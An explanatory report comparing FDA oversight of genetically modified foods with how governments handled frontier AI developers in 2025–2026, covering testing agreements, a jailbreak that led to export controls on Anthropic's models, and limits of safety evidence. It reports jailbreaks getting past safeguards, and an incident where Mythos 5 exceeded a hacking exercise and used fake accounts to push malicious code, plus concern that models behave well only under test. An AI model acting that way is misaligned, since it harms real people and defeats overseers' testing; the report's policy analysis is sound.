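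Some FDA scientists objected. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, wrote that the industry had no data to support its claim that genetic changes would cause no worrying side effects. The head of the agency's veterinary center saw scientific reasons to test and review every modified food before sale. Maryanski said the agency had considered these objections and that everyone was comfortable with the final policy. The FDA also won a lawsuit challenging the policy, which shows that it was lawful but not that the scientists' worries were mistaken.

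The Flavr Savr review became an argument for reviewing later products less extensively. A consumer representative on the advisory panel said the FDA had used a lot of resources reviewing a product that turned out to raise no safety problem. In November 1994 the agency presented seven more products to its advisers, this time using summaries of the companies' data, and the advisers accepted the lighter procedure.

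| | Flavr Savr review, 1991–1994 | Voluntary consultation |
|---|---|---|
| What the company sends | Its safety data, and a petition to approve the marker gene's enzyme | A summary of its own safety assessment, often 50 to 100 pages |
| Who reviews it | FDA scientists, then outside advisers in public | FDA scientists |
| What the public can easily see | The request, the scientists' conclusions, the advisers' meeting and a written summary | The FDA's closing letter and a memo on its evaluation |
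| What the FDA tells the company | The tomato is not significantly altered compared with tomatoes that have a history of safe use | The FDA has no further questions, and the company remains responsible for safety |

The summary describes where the added genes came from, how much new protein the food contains, and whether that protein might be toxic or cause allergies. It also compares the food's nutrients and natural toxins with those of ordinary varieties. The FDA looks for unresolved problems that would justify legal action, and tells companies in its guidance that it "does not conduct a comprehensive scientific review" of their data (FDA 1997).

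When the FDA writes that it has no further questions, it is therefore not approving the food, as Maryanski said. He also said the agency could be confident that foods that had been through the process were as safe as others in the shops. A shopper could reasonably take that as an official finding of safety, but the FDA does not make one for each product.

Consultation is voluntary, like much government testing of AI models, but the FDA can act against unsafe food once it is on sale. Companies consult because they would rather answer the FDA's questions beforehand. In 2006 Maryanski knew of no modified crop that a company had intentionally brought to market without completing a consultation. The FDA proposed in 2001 to make notification compulsory. According to GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, the FDA had not done so by July 2008 because it thought the voluntary system was sufficient.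 FDA's *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* still describes the program as voluntary.

GAO's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) covers the first 50 foods to go through evaluation. Officials at a major biotechnology company said the FDA had seen summaries and sometimes fuller interpretations, but never the raw data. FDA officials replied that criminal penalties deterred false submissions and that their own scientists would generally spot problems. They still agreed with GAO's recommendation to check some raw data at random. GAO also found that the FDA's memos did not clearly explain the scientific reasons for its decisions. Outsiders could request the companies' submissions, but most requests came from competitors.

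A company that had already consulted the FDA about a similar crop could skip the first stage of the process because it knew what information the agency expected. The agency did not need to trust the company any more than before to allow this.

The review did catch mistakes. One company assumed it had transferred only a certain segment of DNA into a tomato. The FDA asked for proof, and the company ran tests and found extra DNA. FDA officials told GAO that companies had always supplied additional data when the agency needed it. But a consumer group, CSPI, examined FDA files and found that developers had not complied with three of six requests, which left the FDA little choice but to finish without the information. CSPI also found obvious errors in three submissions that the FDA had missed. Six requests is a small number, and CSPI was pressing for stricter rules, but its findings are hard to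 reconcile with the officials' claim, which even one refusal would disprove.

### StarLink

The best-known failure happened under compulsory licensing. StarLink corn made its own insecticide, a protein called Cry9C, so its developer needed an EPA license. Company studies showed that Cry9C withstood heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluid, as many food allergens do. According to EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), the agency could not rule out that the protein might cause allergies, but found no other danger. In 1998 it licensed StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use, on condition that the company keep it out of human food.

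The company planned to do this through its growers, who agreed to send StarLink, and any corn grown within 660 feet of it, to feed or industrial buyers. But American farmers and grain dealers routinely mix corn from many fields. Maryanski recalled that FDA officials were "quite dubious" when the company explained its plan to them, but the decision belonged to the EPA.

In September 2000 a laboratory hired by groups opposed to biotechnology found DNA from StarLink corn in taco shells from Washington grocery stores. *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001), a briefing for Congress, reports that Kraft confirmed the result and recalled its shells, and that in November the FDA recalled more than 300 corn products. Aventis, which by then owned StarLink, stopped selling the seed and agreed to buy the entire 2000 crop, at an estimated cost of $60 million to $100 million. Aventis could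 no longer trace the 1999 crop. Consumer groups and officials also found StarLink in Japan and South Korea.

Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a percent of the country's corn land. But the DNA test could detect one StarLink kernel in 100,000, so it would have detected a truckload of StarLink mixed evenly into 10,000 truckloads of other corn.

The EPA had been careful about the protein in StarLink corn and had refused to approve it for food when the evidence was incomplete. But it mistakenly relied on the company to control what thousands of farmers and dealers did with the corn, which the allergy studies could not show the company was able to do. Campaigners found StarLink in food before the EPA, the FDA or Aventis did. The EPA later said it would no longer license a food crop for animal feed alone.

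Some people who had eaten corn products reported falling ill, and the FDA asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to help investigate. The EPA wrote in 2008 that no report between 2001 and 2007 had reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. That is reassuring, but after the recalls people were eating far less of the protein than in 2000.

### Whether the approved crops were safe

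StarLink was never approved as food, so its case is weak evidence about the crops that were. The evidence on the approved crops is favorable. The experts GAO consulted in 2002 agreed that the companies' tests were adequate for judging safety. They included people from consumer groups and scientists from the European Union, some of whom had ethical or cultural objections to the technology. Scientists and regulators also told GAO that they knew of no evidence of long-term harm and of no hypothesis that would predict it.

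The absence of reported harm is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people said nobody could track the health effects of modified foods separately from ordinary ones. A small rise in a common disease could go unnoticed. The case for safety therefore rests mainly on what scientists knew about the added proteins and on comparisons between each crop and its conventional version.

In one case, the tests found a real hazard before the product reached the market. A company had put a Brazil nut protein into soybeans to make better animal feed. Following the FDA's guidance, it tested the protein on people with Brazil nut allergy, and they reacted to it. The company found no practical way to keep the beans out of human food, so it abandoned them.

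The FDA's confidence in the approved crops was therefore probably justified, although it could have checked the companies' data more thoroughly.

### Why Europeans did not share that confidence

American farmers adopted the crops quickly, and by 2001 modified varieties made up about 68% of the soybeans they planted. But by 2002 European regulators had gone several years without approving any new modified foods, and protesters had destroyed crops in the fields.

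Jeremy Rifkin, who campaigned against biotechnology, called the FDA's 1992 policy the turning point. He told activists in more than 30 countries that the United States would let companies sell genetically engineered foods without tests or labels. If the FDA had required both, he said, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition". But Rifkin had an interest in crediting his own campaign, and he had opposed the technology long before the policy.

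Europeans also had reasons for distrust that had nothing to do with the FDA. After years of assuring the public that beef was safe, the British government announced in 1996 that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably spread from cattle to people. The Los Angeles Times (1999) linked the crisis to suspicion of both food and government regulation. Maryanski also cited a dioxin scare, a greater attachment to traditional food, and resentment of large American companies selling an unfamiliar product. He recalled that British shops had sold paste made from essentially the same tomato as the Flavr Savr, and labeled as such. Shoppers had preferred it to ordinary paste, he said, and the trouble came later, with BSE.

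Americans' acceptance of genetically modified food is a good objection to blaming the FDA's procedure for European opposition. If the procedure had been the main cause, Americans should have objected most, since it governed what they ate. But their acceptance is hard to interpret, because the FDA did not require companies to label modified ingredients and many people did not know they were eating them.

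But BSE also helps explain why a regulator's confidence may not spread to the public. British officials had vouched for beef, and people who remembered that had little reason to trust officials who vouched for modified corn. Europeans had even less reason to trust the FDA's opinion, because they had no say in choosing its officials and could not see the companies' raw data. Monsanto had expected this kind of problem in 1986, when it planned to win over its critics as well as the government.

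Robert Shapiro, who led Monsanto's change of strategy in the 1990s, admitted in 1999 that the company had shown "condescension or indeed arrogance". Several industry veterans thought labels would have helped. Thomas Urban, the retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said companies should have insisted on them. The FDA replied that it had no legal basis for requiring labels on foods that did not differ from others in any way that mattered to safety or quality. Companies could still add truthful labels themselves, as Calgene had done with a leaflet explaining how it made its tomato.

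## How governments have dealt with frontier AI developers since 2025

The FDA published guidance for seed companies that wanted its opinion of a modified crop, and it made its closing letters public. AI developers have also dealt with governments mostly by agreement, but in 2026 the US government began to influence which new models people could use, and when, without publishing the standards it applied.

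Officials may have based their treatment of developers on test evidence about a model, on how reliable or difficult a company had been in earlier dealings, or on its political standing, meaning how well its views and allies suit the people in power. Much of the record consists of company statements and remarks by unnamed officials, so the reasons are clear for only a few of the decisions.

### Testing by agreement

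The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers agree to share with it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent institute, NIST.

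Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. People regularly find ways around safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and testing these versions shows officials what the model could do for someone who used one. Because government staff run the tests themselves, they can verify a model's capabilities directly, but only for the models a company hands over.

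The companies include both Anthropic, which had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February, and xAI, whose founder Elon Musk had been a major donor to the president, so the list doesn't suggest favoritism. But the government had renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the administration's priorities. The original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know whether CAISI treats the participating companies alike.

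### An accusation of capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that people were right to fear where AI was heading. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, answered on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

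Clark called the attack perplexing. A week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and would have preferred one federal standard to many state laws. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements, and that many start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

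Sacks named a company, a motive and a method, which is more than many accusations of capture contain. Carpenter and Moss would also want evidence that Anthropic's lobbying produced the laws and that the laws left the public worse off. California legislators had been working on SB 53 for months before Anthropic endorsed it, and the bill's revenue threshold protects the start-ups Sacks was worried about. It is harder to dismiss the narrower charge that a law requiring safety plans costs Anthropic, which already published them, less than it costs a large rival starting from nothing. That advantage would not by itself be capture.

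The accusation was useful to the administration too, because it was trying to stop states from regulating AI.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's next dispute with the government was over military use of its models. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes", which included fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic refused those two uses. The Pentagon ended its agreement with the company and in March 2026 declared it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic went to court to overturn the label (Newstex, *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*). In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition against the label, Fortune (2026) reported, and the court case was still unresolved.

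The argument was about contract terms, not whether the models worked, so test evidence has little to do with this decision. The Pentagon's position was understandable, since a military may not want a supplier to decide which lawful operations its products can support, and it can buy from someone else. That is a good reason to end a contract, but a weak one for officially labelling the company a risk. Legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein calls the attempt legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

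OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which opposes the administration, believes OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the timing alone is not enough to show it.

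### What Executive Order 14409 set up

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is mainly about AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws. It gave agencies 60 days to build classified tests and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models".

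A developer with such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and officials choose these partners together, so that organizations such as banks and utilities can repair their systems before attackers have the same tools. The order rules out mandatory licensing. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer cannot sue under it if it thinks officials have misjudged its model.

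The Congressional Research Service pointed out to Congress that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model. The order also has no criteria for trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside the agency is in a position to catch its mistakes.

### How Anthropic lost two models for 19 days

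Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

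On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and at 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to do so. Late that afternoon the Commerce Department sent a letter under export controls, the rules on passing sensitive technology to foreigners. The letter barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

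Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the legal basis was plausible, though the government did not publish it.

The government's side and Anthropic gave different accounts of that Friday. Sacks, who had left the White House by then, said that a credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown a serious jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He described export controls as a reluctant last resort. Anthropic called the action a misunderstanding and said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

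Anthropic later tested that claim. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report.

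These comparisons don't fully answer the officials' worry, because a technique that gets past the filters to produce output available from other models might also unlock more dangerous capabilities. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Anthropic's best reply is that it had deliberately set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests too, and that the technique unblocked only requests within this safety margin. Tests can show whether it could have gone further.

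Anthropic says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original safeguards were probably better than officials had feared. But this is the company's account of CAISI's view, and by August members of Congress were asking why CAISI no longer published its own reports.

Officials put much of the blame on Anthropic's manner. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one said in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), adding that those people now doubted it. Another source said that the company and the administration seemed to speak different languages. A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given an entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had ended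 that access without needing a threat, and that it had not refused to resolve the Amazon issue.

There were also signs of political hostility. Anthropic brought in an expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Dean Ball, who had briefly advised the administration on AI, wondered whether the White House was using the law to attack the company. A White House official said the Pentagon dispute played no part.

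Amazon's report best explains the timing, since officials had known about the planned launch and had not stopped it. It is a weaker explanation for why they chose such a drastic measure within a day. The officials' remarks suggest they had little patience left for Anthropic. It isn't clear whether they would have been as impatient with a company they liked, or how much politics added to their irritation.

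The White House acted overnight on a warning about a company it distrusted, whereas SEC staff had dismissed a specific warning about Madoff, a man they admired. If nobody in government had reproduced Amazon's result before the letter went out, officials made a similar mistake by accepting a warning too readily.

Formal contact did not protect Anthropic either. The company had regularly discussed cyber risks with the administration, which the Cato Institute (2026) stressed in arguing that developers would now have to be constantly on guard. Anthropic told Axios that it had explicit government approval to release Fable. The White House later insisted, in OpenAI's case, that no such approval exists. If both are right, an official gave Anthropic an assurance that the rest of the government was not bound to honor.

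### What persuaded the government to relent

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for them. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

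By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more ordinary coding requests than before. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, assign technical staff to work beside the government's testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government testing and research.

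DW reported that Lutnick attributed the decision to Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. He also said that officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). These statements refer to both technical fixes and a repaired relationship, but don't show which mattered more. Lutnick's "alignment" could mean that the model was secure or that the company had become more agreeable.

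The promises could also create a new dependence on developers, which most developers would welcome. A testing office with $10 million a year would find it hard to turn down free computing power and expert help, and might then be reluctant to offend the company that supplies them.

### OpenAI's staggered release

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, since before Anthropic's trouble began. On June 24, Lutnick told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group. A source told Axios that the offices intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities, not because the administration was becoming more heavy-handed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the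 request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

The government approved each of the roughly 20 companies that received GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but not such tight control, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Its executives could not explain how officials chose among the customers. OpenAI sent the government a list and received feedback, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company described the arrangement as voluntary but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

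CAISI then did more testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the public could use GPT-5.6 from July 9. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Altman called the process very productive in an interview quoted in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

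| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact before release | Repeated notice to officials, and government testing | About a month of previews and meetings |
| What officials were worried about | A reported jailbreak of a model already on sale | The abilities of a model not yet on sale |
| Means | Export controls | A request |
| Effect | No customer could use either model for the first two weeks, and the public waited 19 days for Fable | About 20 approved companies had the model first, and the public waited 13 days |
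| What came before the limits ended | A new filter, CAISI tests and promises to cooperate | CAISI tests and meetings |
| Officials' account | The company did not take the danger seriously | The company was free to decide |
| Company's account | The jailbreak was narrow and the response excessive | The process was productive, but should not be permanent |

The two companies had very different standing with the administration, yet each had to limit a highly capable model, and each released its model within three weeks. This suggests that officials were responding largely to what the models could do, since favoritism alone would not explain why they held up OpenAI.

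With only two cases, it isn't possible to tell why officials treated OpenAI less severely. It may have fared better because its executives knew how to talk to officials. But its model was also still unreleased, so a polite request was enough, whereas Fable was already public and officials had a specific report that its safeguards had failed. OpenAI had also just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

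Attitudes to Anthropic also varied from one government office to another. In October the company announced an expanded partnership with the federal procurement agency to bring its models to all levels of government.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

On August 3 an official said the framework required by the June order was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished when CBS News checked on September 10, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details.

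More than a dozen AI companies were represented at a closed White House meeting on August 4, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Officials said that only the companies attending would get the details, and that for now the government would not apply the voluntary tests to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

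That exemption suits Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had argued against restricting open models. It may also be justified, since a 30-day delay does little if another developer's comparable model is already free to download. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies persuaded officials with a sound argument or officials reached the same conclusion on their own. If this had gone through rule-making, anyone could at least have read the companies' comments and the agency's reply.

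In September six developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a plan built on independent audits and strong internal controls. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

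### Whether CAISSI is independent

In 2026 the US government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April it hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute became acting director. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Axios gave its operating budget as $15 million, far below the $84 million that one think tank estimated it needed.

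In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

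Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, or let politics influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money. Both could happen, because a well-funded center can still face pressure over its results.

The risk is greatest when the same people negotiate with a company and supervise the people who test its models. Cairncross's office asked OpenAI to limit its release. If his staff promised a company a Thursday launch and CAISSI found a new jailbreak on Wednesday, a tester with an independent director could report it and let others deal with the embarrassment, but one who answered to his staff would have a reason to call it minor. The same arrangement could also hurt a company that the White House dislikes, if testers were pressured to call a minor jailbreak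 serious. There is no public evidence that CAISSI has changed a finding for either reason, but such evidence would be hard to find because the center has stopped publishing its reports.

### Why secret criteria hide both favor and fairness

Suppose a journalist thinks it equally likely that officials decide by test results or by favor. She learns that the company on better terms with the White House released its model sooner. She would expect to see this about 90% of the time if officials decide by favor, and about half the time if they decide by test results, because the friendlier company will often have the safer model. She should therefore raise her estimate of favoritism from 50% to only about 64%.

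Suppose the criteria and results are public, and officials cleared a model that had failed. Officials who follow test results might do this by mistake 5% of the time, and officials who play favorites perhaps half the time. A journalist who had thought both kinds of officials equally likely should now put the chance of favoritism at about 91%.

Publishing the criteria and results would also help honest officials. If officials who follow the results make decisions that match them 95% of the time, and officials who play favorites do so half the time, then three matching decisions in a row could make an observer who initially thought both kinds equally likely 87% confident that the officials were following the evidence. Without published criteria, honest officials can't earn that confidence, just as the company that passed its only test could not prove that it had not run three.

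Some secrecy is justified, because detailed hacking tests could help attackers, and developers who had seen the test questions might train their models to pass them. This doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a decision may take, or what qualifies an organization as a trusted partner. The Center for American Progress points out that an administration could currently give one political party's national committee early access to a model in secret and refuse the other. It has no evidence that anyone has done so and accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it objects that outsiders cannot check.

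OpenAI and Anthropic asked for clearer rules too. Anthropic wants a law that lets the government block dangerous models through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law would give officials more power than the June order does, but it would let a company challenge their decisions on the facts.

### Britain loses its early access

The United Kingdom set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. It has money and skilled staff, and it has dealt with the companies for several years. But, like CAISI, it needs the developers' consent to run such tests.

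In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the request. A senior US official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before other countries got access.

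When Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models on September 22, Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the new models either. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 to domestic and international partners. AISI's director acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1.

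Nobody suggested that AISI was incompetent or that the companies no longer trusted it, and it had helped test Fable's safeguards only months earlier. The American explanation concerned nationality and security, not the quality of the evidence. AISI's skill and good relations had been enough while the companies were free to choose, but they made little difference once a more powerful government objected. The companies' reasons are less clear, though they may have thought the request sensible or been influenced by what happened in June.

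### What signing the European code brings

The European Union relies on a law, the AI Act, which since August 2025 has required companies to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that explains in detail how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the code.

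Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the Commission focuses on checking whether it follows the code. The Commission can also consider commitments under the code when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

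The Commission has told signatories of the code that they can expect more trust from it. A signature alone is a poor reason for trust, since it isn't evidence of a company's competence or past conduct. But it commits the company to specific steps, which the regulator can check even if the company signed without meaning to follow the code.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike CAISI and AISI, the Commission doesn't need a company's agreement to examine its model.

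Outsiders can read the European rules and see who has signed, but they can't easily see the evidence, because companies send their risk reports to the Commission and have to publish at most a summary. This would make it hard to tell whether the Commission was treating two signatories alike. A company fined by the Commission could challenge the decision before the EU's Court of Justice, where the Commission would have to defend its reasons.

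## Whether the safety evidence of AI developers can be checked

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over its safety evidence, as the FDA has long been able to do with drug companies. The FDA's power is valuable because a good trial measures how often a drug harms people, but nobody yet has a comparable test for a frontier AI model.

### Why drug approval is a poor model for AI

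Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked whether governments could license AI models the way they license drugs. Carpenter also modeled why the FDA might approve familiar companies' products sooner. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The possibility of refusal gives companies a reason to test carefully, and the results help the regulator judge when to refuse.

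They argue that this works for drugs because of conditions that took most of a century to develop. A molecule stays the same, so researchers can combine results from thousands of patients. The regulator knows which companies are running trials because they have to register each drug under study. Scientists also know most of what can go wrong. For example, they have studied liver damage for decades and have standard ways to measure it.

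AI models meet these conditions poorly. A customer can change a model by training it further or connecting it to other software, so it is hard to say when it has become a different model or whether the old test results still apply. Unlike a drug that fails in trials, an AI model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, because someone could steal and use it. A regulator might therefore have to approve training as well as sale. Officials may also not know that a model exists.

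The hardest condition to meet is knowing what can go wrong. People can name some dangers of AI but can't say how likely they are, and there may be others nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but testers mostly look for problems they have already thought of. Financial stress tests before 2008 had the same flaw and did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

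Sample sizes also limit what safety tests can show. If 3,000 patients take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate is very probably below one in 1,000, and doctors can watch for rarer cases once the drug is on sale. Similarly, three million test conversations without a dangerous failure would suggest that a model fails dangerously in fewer than one conversation in a million. At ten million conversations a day, that could still mean nearly ten dangerous failures daily. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. The drug trial doesn't need the second assumption, because a liver can't detect a trial and respond differently.

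Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to approval regulation for AI are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't think such regulation is impossible. They recommend learning from lighter rules first, such as registration, incident reports and standardized tests. American drug law developed this way. In 1906 officials could act only against drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and in 1962 the law began to require proof that drugs worked. The main weakness of this approach, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it.

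### Which of these objections have aged

Regulators can see more safety evidence than they could in 2024. Carpenter and Ezell could then cite an American executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Since then, Anthropic has begun publishing long reports on its models' risks, and the European Commission has gained the power to examine a model without the developer's consent.

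Some harms have already occurred. In August 2026 the UK's AISI reported on a hacking exercise in which it had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

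A regulator can at least calculate a rate from this. Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 35% by a standard calculation. But the rate comes from one kind of exercise, on a model without its usual safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how often customers would see such behavior.

The worry that a model might behave well only during testing has become more serious. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training had improved or the models realized they were being evaluated. When two teams with unusually good access disagree about the cause, a regulator can't assume that a lower failure rate means a safer model.

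The enforcement problem has hardly changed. When the US government withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws. The United States now has both parts of approval regulation, testing and refusal, but in different offices. CAISSI can test models but can't refuse them, while the Commerce Department blocked two models without publishing a test that they had failed.

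### What a developer can show a regulator

Developers now offer four main kinds of safety evidence. Test results are the most familiar. A safety framework is a company's published promise about what it will do if its models develop certain dangerous abilities. A risk report is the company's own account of how dangerous its current models are and how well it is controlling them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step.

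| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Scores on public tests, by repeating them on a released model | Results for unreleased models and versions without safeguards, and whether the company ran other tests |
| Safety framework | What the company promised, and how its promises have changed | Whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the company kept its promises |
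| Risk report | Whether the reasoning is consistent and fits public incidents | Monitoring records, the company's own use of its models, and anything it left out |
| Safety case | Whether the conclusion follows from the claims | Most of the evidence for each claim |

Outsiders who can run their own tests may still be unable to rule out dangerous abilities, because it is much harder to show that a model can't do something dangerous than to show that it can. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks, and said it would need more hard ones to do so.

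Under safety frameworks, the company itself usually decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can compare these with the old thresholds, but judging whether a model has crossed them takes private data. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe from automated research, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

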